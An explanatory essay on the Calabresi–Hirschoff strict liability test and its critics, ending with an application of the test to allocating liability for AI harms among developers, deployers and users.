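# The Calabresi–Hirschoff strict liability test and its use for AI developers and deployers

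## The 1972 article and its test

The Calabresi–Hirschoff test is a proposed legal rule for deciding who should pay for an accident. It belongs to tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which an injured person can claim money from whoever a court holds responsible. Most tort claims rest on negligence, under which the injurer pays only if he failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, he pays for the harm he caused even if he was careful.

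Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor and a founder of the economic analysis of law, and Jon Hirschoff of Indiana University published *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* in the *Yale Law Journal* in May 1972. They proposed that a court should ask which party was best placed to judge whether an accident was worth avoiding and to act on that judgment, and make that party bear the loss. The court would no longer decide for itself whether the accident was worth avoiding.

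The proposal came out of the difficulty American courts had in deciding what counted as a "defect" in a product. According to the legal textbook site Open Casebook, American tort law came to recognise during the 1960s a duty that products should not cause unexpected harm, whether or not the maker was negligent. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California was the first to hold a manufacturer strictly liable when a defect in its product injures someone, and other states followed.

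The two obvious definitions of a defect don't work. If a defect is anything that went wrong, nearly every accident reveals one, because somebody could have designed a safer product. The manufacturer would become a general insurer of its customers, which strict liability had never required, even in areas where it had long applied, such as blasting and workers' compensation. If a defect is a failure to meet the custom of the trade, manufacturers owe nothing when their whole industry is careless. Calabresi and Hirschoff thought such a rule would be even worse than negligence at reducing accident costs.

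Courts mostly rejected both definitions and asked narrower questions about whether the warning was adequate, whether the victim used the product properly, and whether the victim knowingly took a risk. Calabresi and Hirschoff thought these were good questions, but the judges had no theory of what connected them. Many opinions ended up quibbling over words. Others weighed the cost of the accident against the cost of preventing it, which is the negligence inquiry that strict liability was supposed to replace.

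### The Hand test and its mirror image

The economic version of that inquiry comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). The crew of a tug rearranged the lines holding a group of barges, and one barge came loose, hit another ship and sank. Nobody was on board. As Anderson recounts in *The Missing Theory of Variable Selection*, one question for Hand was whether the barge's owner had a duty to keep a watchman there. His answer depended on three quantities, and a party is negligent if

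B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution that the party did not take, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, gives the same inequality as the condition for breach of the duty of care.

It is doubtful how far courts use the formula. The legal scholar Richard Wright found that Hand mentioned it in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and never applied it to settle whether someone was negligent. By contrast, Feldman and Frost (1998), in *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules*, read *Carroll Towing* as a case where the barge's owner failed the test, because a watchman would have cost less than the expected loss. The dispute hardly weakens the 1972 article. Calabresi and Hirschoff accepted, for the sake of argument, their contemporary Richard Posner's view that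 the Hand test exists to minimise the sum of accident costs and avoidance costs. They then asked how well it would do that if courts applied it perfectly.

The avoidance cost to compare with the loss from an accident is the cost per accident prevented. If a $100 safety device would prevent ten equally serious accidents, that cost is $10. A precaution can also reduce accident costs without preventing accidents, as when a car's design protects its occupants in a crash.

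The article's example shows where the Hand test goes wrong. An accident will cost $100. The injurer could prevent it for $5, the victim for $50. If neither does anything, both are negligent, since each could have avoided a $100 loss for less than $100. But under the traditional defence of contributory negligence, a victim who was also careless recovers nothing. The injurer knows that the victim will therefore spend $50 to avoid losing $100, so he doesn't spend the $5. The accident doesn't happen, but preventing it has cost $45 more than necessary.

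Abolishing the defence only moves the error to other cases. Feldman and Frost give an example with an expected loss of $100, a precaution that would cost the injurer $30 and one that would cost the victim $25. With no defence, the injurer expects to pay for any accident and spends $30, and the victim, expecting this, spends nothing. Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed keeping the defence but allowing it only where the injurer's precaution would have cost more than the victim's. The injurer then spends $5 in the first example, and the victim spends $25 in the second.

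Calabresi and Hirschoff did not think the extra $45 mattered much. Even with the full defence, the Hand test in theory prevents every accident worth preventing, though sometimes at too high a price. They cared more that the opposite rule would do equally well. Under the reverse Hand test, the injurer pays unless the victim could have avoided the accident for less than it cost. With a mirror-image defence, a negligent victim still recovers if the injurer was also negligent. This version gets the original example right, but if the victim's precaution costs $5 and the injurer's $50, the injurer will spend the $50. Comparing the costs of the two precautions fixes this, as it fixed the corresponding flaw in the Hand test.

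Feldman and Frost went through every possible ordering of the three costs, in a model where one party's precaution is enough to prevent the accident and both parties know all the costs and the law. For the corrected versions of the two tests their results come down to this:

| Who could prevent the accident for less than it costs | Corrected Hand test | Corrected reverse Hand test |
| --- | --- | --- |
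| Both parties | The cheaper one prevents it | The cheaper one prevents it |
| Injurer only | Injurer prevents it | Injurer prevents it |
| Victim only | Victim prevents it | Victim prevents it |
| Neither | It happens; victim bears the loss | It happens; injurer bears the loss |

The rules differ only in the last row. If the accident costs $100 and the cheapest precaution open to anyone costs $120, nobody should take the precaution, and nobody will under either rule. The Hand test leaves the $100 loss with the victim, while the reverse test shifts it to the injurer. This changes who bears the loss but not the number of accidents.

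All of this assumes perfect foresight, and Calabresi and Hirschoff argued that almost any rule works under that assumption. An all-knowing agency would also get every case right if it ordered the right party to take the right precaution and set a heavy enough penalty for disobedience. So theoretical perfection is no reason to choose one rule over another. The choice should depend on how each rule performs when information costs money, when people fail to act on what they know, when moving a loss through the courts is expensive, and when the person who formally pays can pass the loss on, for instance to an insurer.

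### A test in two parts

Under either version of the Hand test, a judge or jury carries out a cost-benefit analysis after the event. Calabresi and Hirschoff would take that job away from them. The court would decide only which party was in the better position

1. to compare the costs of the accident with the costs of avoiding it, and
2. to act on that comparison once made.

That party bears the loss, whatever the comparison would have shown. It has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it would prevent. If a precaution costs more, the party can go on as before and pay for the accidents. Because the party bears both costs, the court doesn't need to know which is larger.

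The article calls this party the cheapest cost avoider. The term has caused trouble because many later writers use it for whoever has the cheapest precaution, who may be a different party. Suppose the injurer in the $100 example has a $5 precaution available but no way to discover the hazard, which the victim knows all about. The victim may well be the cheapest cost avoider in the 1972 sense, even though the injurer has the cheapest precaution.

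That example also raises the question of what to do when one party is better at weighing and another at acting. Calabresi and Hirschoff wrote in a footnote that the court must then weigh the parties' comparative advantages, but they gave no formula for doing so. They recalled a thought experiment from Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), in which the loss falls on an arbitrary person, who then decides whom it would be most worthwhile to bribe into behaving differently. That person would choose whoever is best at the two tasks taken together. This clarifies what the court is looking for, though a judge would still have to estimate the answer.

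### The drug that costs some users a leg

The article's longest example is a product that causes one in a million of its users to lose a leg. A manufacturer that gave no warning would ordinarily be liable. If it did warn, the user would know the odds, but he could make an intelligent comparison only if he had some reason to think he was the one in a million and there was something else he could take instead.

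The manufacturer can't tell who will be harmed either, but Calabresi and Hirschoff argued that this leaves it no better off than the user only if the product is taken as fixed. Over time the manufacturer can look for a safer drug, or for a test that identifies the people at risk, and it can compare the cost of that research with the harm to users who are now losing legs. No consumer can make that comparison. The manufacturer's chances of success may be poor, but the liability test only requires it to be better placed than the user.

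If the manufacturer sells a test for susceptibility together with the drug and the warning, this could be enough to make the user the cheapest cost avoider. Much depends on how accurate and easy to use the test is. But even with a perfect test, the user also needs an alternative. If the product is a cosmetic with many close substitutes, a user who learns that he is at risk can buy another brand, and the loss should probably stay with him if he doesn't. If it is the only drug that will save his life, he will take it whatever the test shows. The loss then stays with the manufacturer under the second part of the Calabresi–Hirschoff test, because the user knows the risk but can't usefully act on that knowledge.

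Real choices fall in between. A contraceptive pill might carry a risk of thrombosis for women whom a blood test can identify, while another pill is slightly less reliable and other methods are effective but awkward. Calabresi and Hirschoff thought the user might be the better judge in this case. They reached the opposite conclusion about two drugs for the same serious disease, one with a one-in-a-million risk of losing a leg and the other with the same risk of losing an arm. A violinist and an Olympic runner would each have a preference, but most patients have no meaningful choice, and with a risk so small, leaving the loss on them would do little to encourage research.

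Calabresi and Hirschoff accepted the obvious objection that liability might drive companies out of the drug business or make them produce less, but they found it hard to see what users could do about the risk, even in the long run. If drug production did fall too far, they thought a government subsidy would be a much better remedy than denying liability. A lump-sum tax on whoever could avoid the costs most cheaply in the long run would fund it. A manufacturer able to identify high-risk users could also charge them more. Only a legislature could set up such a tax and subsidy, so the reply is stronger as economics than as advice to a judge deciding a single case.

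### Mowers, baseballs and assumption of risk

Courts had particular trouble with products that people use in ways the maker didn't intend. A lawnmower's design may not protect someone who drives it along the pavement, but Calabresi and Hirschoff did not regard that as a defect for which the manufacturer should pay the driver. But they thought a warning not to mow where there are rocks should not protect the manufacturer when a rock hits someone else, and possibly not even when it hits the user. Manufacturers forbid many uses they have every reason to expect, while some uses that break no instruction are so odd that only the user could have weighed them up.

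If the mower driver had an excellent reason for being on the pavement, the benefits of his conduct outweighed the risks and he was not negligent. His strict liability claim still fails, because he knew what he was doing and why, and the manufacturer did not. Conversely, a factory worker who handles a machine carelessly is negligent, but his employer should still pay, because the employer knows that workers are sometimes careless and can judge whether to buy a machine that is harder to misuse. Calabresi and Hirschoff argue that this is why contributory negligence had not always been a defence to strict liability.

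Calabresi and Hirschoff used the same reasoning to reinterpret assumption of risk, a doctrine that in its original sense bars a claim by someone who voluntarily and reasonably chose to meet a known danger. Their example is a spectator at a baseball game who sits in an unscreened stand and is hit on the head by a ball. Wild balls are a known feature of baseball, and the spectator may be better placed than the club to decide whether an unscreened seat is worth the risk. If he is, he bears the loss regardless of fault on either side, even if a court would have found that the club should have put up a screen. They concluded that assumption of risk is strict liability of the victim, the counterpart of strict liability of the injurer.

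Calabresi and Hirschoff found the pattern in much older law as well. A keeper of tigers is strictly liable when a tiger mauls someone, but not when it eats the neighbour's grass, and perhaps not when the person mauled is a zoologist who entered the cage to study it. They argued that the courts in such cases had looked at who knew more about the risk and who could more easily have avoided it, rather than whether anyone should keep tigers or whether the zoologist was being reasonable.

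Assumption of risk had a bad reputation by 1972, and Calabresi and Hirschoff thought it was deserved. Courts had applied the doctrine to people with no real knowledge of the danger and no real choice, above all injured workers in the years before workers' compensation. Posner had defended it with the case of a railway brakeman who took a job on a train without the standard safety equipment, arguing that the doctrine let men with a taste for risk earn money by taking it. Calabresi and Hirschoff replied that a rule making the railway liable would have allowed the same bargain, since the railway could have paid the brakeman to give up his claim, but it would have had to tell him what he was giving up. They acknowledged that this reply depends on the railway having known more about the danger than the brakeman did.

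### The case against negligence, and the place of prohibition

Calabresi and Hirschoff argued that their test is easier to apply than the Hand test, though they admitted that courts could misapply it as readily as they had misapplied assumption of risk. To find the cheapest cost avoider, a court asks questions such as which party knew more about the risks and had more alternatives. To apply the Hand test, it must put figures on the costs of the accident and the precaution, and the judge or jury will estimate these subjectively. They also argued that a court seeking the best result under a Hand test faces every difficulty of the strict liability test, because it must work out who could act most cheaply, and then has to get the cost-benefit analysis right as well.

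That last argument is sound for the corrected Hand test, in which the court compares the two parties' precautions. It is weaker against the cruder rule that courts actually had. Under that rule, a jury can decide whether the defendant's precaution was worth taking, and then whether the plaintiff's was, without comparing the two. Calabresi and Hirschoff gave no evidence on how often juries get either kind of question wrong, so their claim rests on the nature of the questions.

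Anderson also gives the 1972 test some support. The argument in *Carroll Towing* was about a watchman, but the court could equally have asked whether the barge should have been built to survive a collision or whether the other ship could have kept clear. Nearly every accident has many possible precautions, and Anderson concludes that there is no satisfactory general theory for deciding which ones to count. A court applying the 1972 test can leave most of that search to the party it selects, which has a reason to look for precautions that would never occur to a judge, including drugs that don't exist yet. The court still needs a rough idea of what each side could have done to decide which was better placed.

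A court can also save effort by answering the question once for a whole class of accidents. American courts had done so for blasting, where the blaster almost always pays, because looking for the rare victim who was better placed would take more effort than it was worth. In product cases, they let the manufacturer try to show that the particular user was the better judge.

The second advantage Calabresi and Hirschoff saw in their test was less interference by the state. Under a Hand test, an official body decides whether someone's conduct was worthwhile, whereas under theirs it decides only who should make that judgment. They doubted that this explained the popularity of strict liability, though, because legislatures had meanwhile been passing more prohibitions of dangerous conduct, notably on car safety, and prohibitions are the most intrusive form of intervention.

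Calabresi and Hirschoff thought the two trends had the same cause. When the community can be fairly confident that some conduct isn't worth its costs, it should forbid the conduct and enforce the ban with criminal penalties or uninsurable fines. When there is serious doubt, it should choose the party best able to decide and leave the decision to that party. Negligence is an awkward mix of the two approaches. The court makes the collective judgment, and may get it wrong, but enforces it only through damages, so a defendant who disagrees can pay them and carry on as before.

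## Several possible payers, and the test's critics, 1972 to 2016

So far the discussion has assumed one injurer and one victim, each of whom bears whatever loss the court assigns him. In practice, a manufacturer passes the cost of a judgment to its insurer, or to its customers through higher prices, and a victim's health insurer pays the hospital bill. Even if the victim is the better judge of a risk, Calabresi and Hirschoff saw no point in leaving the loss with him if someone else will end up bearing it, so the court has to compare the people who will ultimately pay.

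### Categories and insurance

Those people usually form a category, such as factory owners, product users or workers. Suppose the users of a power tool know it well, but nearly all of them have health insurance that costs the same whatever tools they use. A loss left with an injured user then falls on policyholders in general, who know nothing about the tool. The manufacturer is probably the better choice, even though the user would have been a good judge. Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted a single rule for each category, based on how far its members usually pass their losses on, that would apply to insured and uninsured victims alike.

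In theory a court could apply a Hand test to categories too, but Calabresi and Hirschoff thought this almost impossible in practice, because a negligence trial is about what a particular person did, and it seems unfair to call a whole category careless. They suspected that this helped explain why negligence was losing favour. Courts spent a great deal finding out which of two drivers was at fault, and then insurers paid. Their example of the realism they wanted was a federal court's refusal in May 1972 to dismiss a claim against the entire explosives industry for injuries to children.

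The court must also decide how broad a category to use, and the law on this differed from one area to another. Blasters had to pay even if the victim was foolish or unusually fragile. Some courts made an exception if the blaster had chosen a spot that looked deserted, because anyone who turned up there was arguably the better judge of the danger. Product cases left more room for argument about the individual user.

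Legislatures created workers' compensation, which divides losses by type of injury instead of type of accident. A fixed schedule sets the payment at what an ordinary worker would lose, so a great violinist who takes a job in a foundry and crushes his hand recovers no more than that. Calabresi and Hirschoff found this reasonable, because the violinist knows better than the foundry what his hands are worth to him. He has no such advantage when a stranger's blasting injures him. But an employer can't avoid liability by warning a worker that a machine is dangerous. The same warning might protect the manufacturer against a private buyer, who can more easily decide not to use the machine.

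### When a third party is hurt

A lawnmower throws a stone, which hits a passer-by. There are now two possible payers besides the victim, and it is tempting to ask only whether the manufacturer or the user was better placed. Calabresi and Hirschoff thought courts went wrong by doing this, because the passer-by's claim depends on how each of them compares with him. Their rule works as follows:

1. If the third-party victim's own category is the best placed of the three, the loss stays with him.
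2. If the manufacturer and the user are both better placed than he is, he can recover from either.
3. If he sues the one who is not the cheapest cost avoider, that defendant can bring the other into the case, or pay and then claim indemnity.
4. If it is very clear which defendant was better placed, and joining the other or claiming indemnity would be very expensive, the court should reject a claim against the wrong one.

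The last step applies the test to the choice of defendant. If the victim is best able to sue the right party, he loses his claim by suing the wrong one, which gives him a reason to choose correctly. In all other cases, the victim is paid without having to sort out the relationship between manufacturer and user, and the loss should still reach the cheapest cost avoider through indemnity, provided that party can pay. Calabresi and Hirschoff did not discuss what happens when it has no money, in which case the loss would stay with whoever paid the victim.

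A manufacturer will often reply that it warned the user. Under the 1972 rule, the warning defeats a third party's claim against the manufacturer only if it is so clearly adequate that it settles the matter between manufacturer and user, and if the victim knows enough about this after the accident to be well placed to pick the right defendant. Calabresi and Hirschoff criticised courts for assuming that drug makers had done their duty to patients by warning doctors. A doctor who has been told of a small risk in a valuable drug may still be worse placed than the manufacturer to weigh that risk against the cost of finding a safer drug.

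### Fletcher and reciprocal risk

Four months before the article appeared, the legal scholar George Fletcher had attacked the idea of using tort law to reduce costs. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) argued that courts should ask what is fair between the two parties, regardless of the social value of the defendant's activity. In his view, a victim may recover if the defendant exposed him to a risk greater in degree and different in kind from any the victim imposed in return. The defendant can still avoid liability with an excuse, for example that he could not have known of the risk.

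A pilot endangers the people under his flight path, who do nothing to endanger him, so he pays if he crashes on them. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other equally, so neither pilot is liable for a collision unless he flew negligently. Fletcher used the same idea to explain liability for wild animals, blasting and crop dusting. It also explains why ordinary drivers aren't strictly liable, since they all impose much the same risk on one another.

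Calabresi and Hirschoff replied that reciprocity often gives the same answer as their test and that theirs is better when the two differ. Their example is a farmer who dusts the crops on 500 acres of irrigated desert. Someone who knows about the dust could build his home on any of 500,000 equally attractive, dust-free acres, but chooses the acre next to the farm. The resident imposes no risk on the farmer, so under Fletcher's principle the farmer should pay when the resident breathes the dust. Under the 1972 test, the resident bears the loss because he could easily have compared the risk with the alternatives and lived elsewhere. They argued that if Fletcher answered that the resident created the risk by moving there, reciprocity would become a label for results reached on other grounds.

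The example shows that reciprocity can miss an obvious way to avoid harm, but it is an easy case because the resident gives up nothing by living elsewhere. Fletcher's harder question is why someone who endangered nobody should bear the cost of another person's activity merely because he was better at judging the danger. Calabresi and Hirschoff had no general answer. They knew of no complete theory of what people deserve, and they accepted that a liability rule could be rejected as unjust but did not say when.

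They also disagreed with Fletcher about whether judges may consider the distribution of wealth and losses. They pointed out that courts had openly done so, for instance by asking which side could spread a loss more widely. They expected judges and juries applying the new test to favour one side on such grounds when it was unclear who was better placed, and sometimes even when it was clear. They thought this would make hard cases easier to decide, though observers would struggle to tell which consideration had been decisive. The admission weakens the case for the test as a guide to behaviour, since a company can't respond well to a rule if it can't predict who will pay.

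### Posner's objections

Posner (1973), in *Strict Liability*, replied that economic theory gives no general reason to prefer strict liability to negligence. An injurer who pays for every accident still won't spend more on a precaution than the accidents it prevents would cost, so he takes the same care under either rule. Strict liability gives injurers more reason to look for new safety measures, but victims less reason to do so. It may also produce more claims, even if each is simpler to decide. Only evidence could show which of these effects matter more.

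Much of this criticism applies to a rule that makes injurers pay in every case, but the 1972 test leaves the loss with the victim when he is the better judge. The drug example depends on the manufacturer being able to do useful research that a patient can't. The test does have a real difficulty when it would be best for both sides to take some care, because the party the court doesn't select then has less reason to do its part. Nor had anyone shown that courts would save money by switching.

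Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, criticized Calabresi again, this time over his 1970 book. He called the book a classic and the goal of finding the cheapest cost avoider a "justifiably influential simplification", but objected that Calabresi had condemned negligence without studying how it worked and had offered no practical replacement. Later research indicated that negligence liability does reduce accidents, including car accidents. Calabresi had also claimed that workers' compensation greatly reduced accidents at work, whereas Posner thought it might have increased them by making workers less careful.

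Not all of this criticism applies to the 1972 article, which does propose a replacement. Posner also accused the book of treating every accident as a matter between two parties, but that hardly describes the article, which has a rule for passers-by. The lack of evidence is a fair complaint about both works. If workers do become less careful when the employer pays, Calabresi and Hirschoff should have counted that cost before choosing the employer in their factory example.

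A more radical objection is that courts can't identify the cheapest cost avoider at all. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises the economist Mario Rizzo's view that technology changes too fast, and foresight and social cost are too hard to determine, for judges to make such comparisons. Rizzo would hold people liable for the harm they cause, however reasonably they acted. His objection does apply to the 1972 test. Calabresi and Hirschoff could answer that a court only has to judge the parties relative to each other, which is easy enough with a drug company and a patient but much harder with two well-informed companies.

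### How carefully and how much

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separated how carefully someone does a thing from how much of it he does. Even a careful driver has some accidents, and he has more if he drives more. Suppose an extra trip is worth $3 to him and adds $5 of expected harm to pedestrians despite his care. Under negligence he makes the trip, because he has taken reasonable care and won't have to pay for any harm, but under strict liability he stays at home because he would expect to pay more than the trip is worth to him.

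A court can rarely measure how much people drive, let alone how much each trip is worth to them, so it can rarely judge whether a trip was worth making. This is a strong argument for the 1972 approach, in which avoidance costs include giving up an activity, and the person who knows the activity's value decides whether it is worth it. The argument supports injurer liability only when the injurer's activity is the one worth limiting. If he always pays for accidents that happen despite due care, the pedestrian has no financial reason to cross the road less often. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) states the theorem, which follows from Shavell's work, that no conventional rule can give both sides the right incentive, because each rule puts the losses from faultless accidents entirely on one side.

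The argument also bears on the dispute with Fletcher. American courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Reciprocity offers a reason to require that they be uncommon, because a risk that few people create is unlikely to be mutual. Shavell (2018), in *The Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argued that courts should drop this requirement because hunting, construction and railways are common and dangerous, and tend to cause too much harm without strict liability. The 1972 test also has no exemption for common activities.

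### When neither party knows who is cheaper

Parties can respond to a liability rule only if they can tell in advance who will be liable. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, modelled two strangers, either of whom could prevent an accident alone. Each knows the cost of his own precaution but only the range and likelihood of the other's costs. After an accident, a court learns both costs and puts the whole loss on the party with the cheaper precaution. The model also applies when two injurers endanger a third party who cannot protect himself.

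The danger is free riding. If one party takes care, he also protects the other from liability, so each may hope that the other will act. Let *h* be the harm and *F(c)* the probability that the other party's precaution costs *c* or less. For two parties with the same range of costs, the best cut-off, below which each should act, satisfies

c = (1 − F(c)) × h

but Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa calculated that under the liability rule the parties will use

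c = (1 − F(c))² × h

Suppose the harm is $100 and each party's precaution is equally likely to cost any amount from $0 to $100. Each should act when his precaution costs less than $50, but on their calculation he will act only when it costs less than about $38.

That calculation gets the square by wrongly treating two probabilities as independent. It multiplies the probability that the other party does nothing by the probability that the other's precaution would have cost more, but both depend on the same unknown cost. For example, suppose a party with a $45 precaution expects the other to act only if the other's precaution costs less than $50. If the first party does nothing, an accident happens half the time, and in every such case the other's precaution would have cost more than $50. The first party therefore expects to pay $50 and will take the $45 precaution. When the parties have the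 same range of costs, the rule does produce the right cut-off.

Free-riding can still arise when the parties' costs follow different patterns. One party may then take precautions up to a higher cost than the other does. If the first party does nothing, the other may also do nothing and then turn out to have had the cheaper precaution, so the first party has too little reason to act.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa preferred fines for failing to take care, whether or not an accident follows. A regulator would need to know the likely range of costs, though not each individual's costs. The two acknowledged comparing liability with an ideal regulator. Their alternative was to make the cheaper avoider pay either for the accident or for the other party's precaution. But then courts would have to hear cases in which no accident had happened and decide, for example, whether a motorist who slowed down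 had prevented a crash.

The model addresses the narrower idea of the cheapest precaution, and the paper cites the legal scholar Stephen Gilles for the distinction between that idea and the 1972 test. The paper also assumes that a precaution never costs more than the accident. This removes the question of whether the accident is worth avoiding at all, which Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted the chosen party to answer.

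The model exposes a weakness in the 1972 test if courts choose the payer afresh after each accident. Deciding by category avoids this weakness, because a manufacturer that knows it will pay can't count on the user to pay instead. In the example with equal ranges of costs, naming one payer in advance gives an average total cost of $50, as low as any pair of cut-offs can achieve. Under other assumptions, naming one payer in advance can be wasteful, since that party will sometimes spend $90 on a precaution when the other could have spent $5.

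### Sharing the loss

The 1972 test places the whole loss on one party. In criticizing the 1970 book, Posner denied that dividing damages would affect behaviour any differently. Carbonara and colleagues showed that it can when neither side was negligent. In their model, an injurer and a victim both take reasonable care, but each still decides how much of a risky activity to do. The law makes the injurer bear a share, σ, of the remaining losses, and the victim bears 1 − σ. Each party expands his activity until the benefit of a little more equals his share of the extra expected loss. Ideally each would take the full extra loss into account, but they can't both do so because their shares add up to only one.

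Negligence sets σ at 0 and strict liability sets it at 1. The best value is often in between and depends on the factors below, each considered with the others held equal.

| Factor | Injurer bears the loss | Parties share it | Victim bears the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of the activities | Injurer's is much riskier | About equal | Victim's is much riskier |
| Value of the activities | Victim's is much more valuable | About equal | Injurer's is much more valuable |
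| Risk and value together | Victim's is safer and more valuable | One is riskier but more valuable | Injurer's is safer and more valuable |
| Gains from doing more | Victim's gains grow | Both parties' gains shrink | Injurer's gains grow |
| Dislike of financial risk | Victim only | Both | Injurer only |

The sixth factor is how the activities interact. Walking and cycling are more dangerous on the same trail than apart, so it can be better to put the whole loss on one group and discourage its activity. Moderate amounts of two pollutants may do less harm than a large amount of one, which favours sharing the loss.

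The main example is a collision in bad weather between a car and a truck. Both drivers are taking care, and only the car is damaged. The truck's journey is worth more but creates more risk. If the car's driver bears the loss, there will be too much truck traffic, and if the truck's driver bears it, there will be too much car traffic. Dividing the loss limits both kinds of traffic. It needn't make either driver careless, since a driver who fails to take reasonable care is still liable for negligence.

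Carbonara and colleagues treated these factors as part of Calabresi's principle, which they said "stands untouched". They were writing about the 1970 book, but sharing the loss also challenges the 1972 test, at least where the two sides are about equally well placed. In such cases, the test would put the whole loss on one side because of a small, uncertain difference, whereas sharing it would limit the damage from a wrong choice.

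The model still leaves out much of what Calabresi and Hirschoff cared about. It depends on courts setting the right standard of care, a cost-benefit judgment that Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted to take away from courts. It also assumes that neither party understands the danger better than the other. When one party can investigate a hazard and the other can't see it, dividing the loss weakens the incentive of the only party able to act on it.

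## Developer, deployer or user: applying the test to AI

An AI system often passes through several organisations before it harms anyone. A developer trains a model and supplies it to others. A deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, builds the model into its own product or operations. A user operates the resulting system or relies on it, and it may harm a third party who had no part in developing, deploying or using it. One company can be both developer and deployer, as Google is when it offers its own chatbot to the public.

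### How the idea reached AI

Writers on AI liability have mostly adopted the phrase "cheapest cost avoider", or "least-cost avoider", rather than the two-part test of 1972. In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) argued that liability should fall on the least-cost avoider, defined as the party that can minimise harm at the lowest cost. They cited nothing by Calabresi. This narrow definition leaves out who is best placed to find out whether a precaution is worth taking.

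Some argue that AI moves control from users towards producers. The driver of an ordinary car makes most of the decisions that cause or avoid an accident, but in an autonomous car the producer makes many more of them through the car's design. They would still leave some liability with the operator, who decides when to use the system, supervises it and keeps it up to date.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argued in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024) that a court need not attribute each output of an AI system to one party. It can instead ask whether the user or the developer was in the best position to prevent or reduce the harm. Sharkey credited this theory to Calabresi but cited none of his works. Ifeoma Ajunwa, who reviewed the essay for the online journal Jotwell in 2025, traced the idea to *The Costs of Accidents*, not to the 1972 article. In 2022,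 writing about online shopping platforms, Sharkey had already equated the cheapest cost avoider with the party that has a superior ability to prevent harm. That covers the ability to act on the cost comparison in the 1972 test, but not the ability to make the comparison.

Sharkey's main evidence that judges can use the idea is *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). The US Supreme Court considered whether a company that makes equipment such as pumps and turbines must warn of the danger from asbestos parts added later. Six justices held that it must, because it would often be in a better position to warn than the parts manufacturer. The three dissenters thought that the parts manufacturer understood the danger best. On Sharkey's reading, both sides were looking for the cheapest cost avoider. So judges applying the same test can still disagree about which party that is, at least when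 both candidates are well-informed companies, as a developer and a deployer often are. The case also concerned only a duty to warn, which is a narrower issue than who should bear the whole loss.

Sharkey is right that a court can compare the parties without knowing how a model arrived at a particular output. But the court needs to know roughly what kind of accident occurred. If a bank's AI assistant sends money to the wrong account, the cause may be the model or the software the bank built around it, and the best-placed party may depend on the cause.

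### What each party knows

The developer knows how it trained and tested the model. The deployer knows how its business uses the model, including how much money the model can move and whom a mistake would hurt. The user knows the task at hand but often can't judge the answer. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that when nobody can follow a system's reasoning, people can supervise it only by checking its outputs in some other way. A doctor can check a diagnosis against her training, but someone without that training may have nothing to check it against.

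A person who can intervene in an automated system may not know when to do so. Buiten and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which involved automated flight software that was not AI. Boeing meant the software to work in the background, so the pilots' manual did not mention it. The pilots were at the controls, but they were poorly placed to weigh a risk that nobody had told them about.

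There is some indirect evidence on what companies know. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They compared these with the risk warnings that companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission give their investors. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after. The share in which the company had already disclosed that type of risk varied with its role:

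| Company's role in the incident | Type of risk disclosed beforehand |
| --- | --- |
| Provided the AI system | 58% |
| Provided and deployed it | 38% |
| Only deployed it | 24% |

A "provider" here is whoever supplied the finished system, who may not have developed the model inside it. The figures are consistent with the idea that suppliers understand AI risks better than deployers do. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about product defects, which can omit risks specific to AI. They also note that a provider can change a system without telling the deployer.

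But this is weak evidence about who should pay. Companies must disclose only the risks that matter to investors, so a deployer may know about a danger without having to disclose it. The gap may also be due to a few companies. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, and it sells cars to private drivers, who don't count as deployers. The sample leaves out companies that don't file with the Commission, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Allmendinger and colleagues also did not measure who could have prevented the incidents. Even the roles were sometimes hard to establish. Two language models coded the incidents, and their codings matched less closely on who had deployed a system than on who had provided it.

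### What each party can change

The developer can retrain a model, test it for longer, restrict what it does or decide not to release it. The deployer can choose another model, limit the system's access to money and records, or have a person approve its decisions. The user can sometimes check an answer or look elsewhere, but an employee whose employer requires her to use the system has little choice.

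Much depends on whether the developer hosts the model, which means running it on its own computers and answering customers' requests. A developer that hosts the model can correct a fault for everyone at once, look for patterns of dangerous use and close accounts. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training, anyone can download and run a copy. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the old copies or see how people use them, and a deployer can train the safeguards out of its own copy.

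When a model's weights can be downloaded, the test therefore shifts the loss towards whoever runs the copy, especially for dangers that arise after release. The developer still chose how to train and test the model and whether to publish it, much like the manufacturer in the 1972 article, which could look for a safer drug. The US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which Sharkey cites, is more lenient towards developers. It places responsibility on those most able to prevent bad outcomes, and not on the open-source developer of a component in someone else's commercial product. That seems right for a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software, but it is harder to defend for a large company that spent months testing a model and knew its faults.

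### Who pays in the end

Contracts can move a loss after a court has assigned it. In 2018, IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease, became the first autonomous AI diagnostic device the US Food and Drug Administration allowed on the market. Sharkey reports that its maker indemnifies the physicians who use it. The company that designed the software would therefore ultimately pay for a judgment against a physician, and it would probably also be the liable party under the 1972 test.

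A developer can just as easily write terms that require its customers to indemnify it. A large bank may have agreed to such a term after real bargaining over who can manage the risk. Like the brakeman in Posner's example, a small business that accepts standard terms may not know what danger it is taking on. A court that cares about who finally pays would have to treat the two contracts differently.

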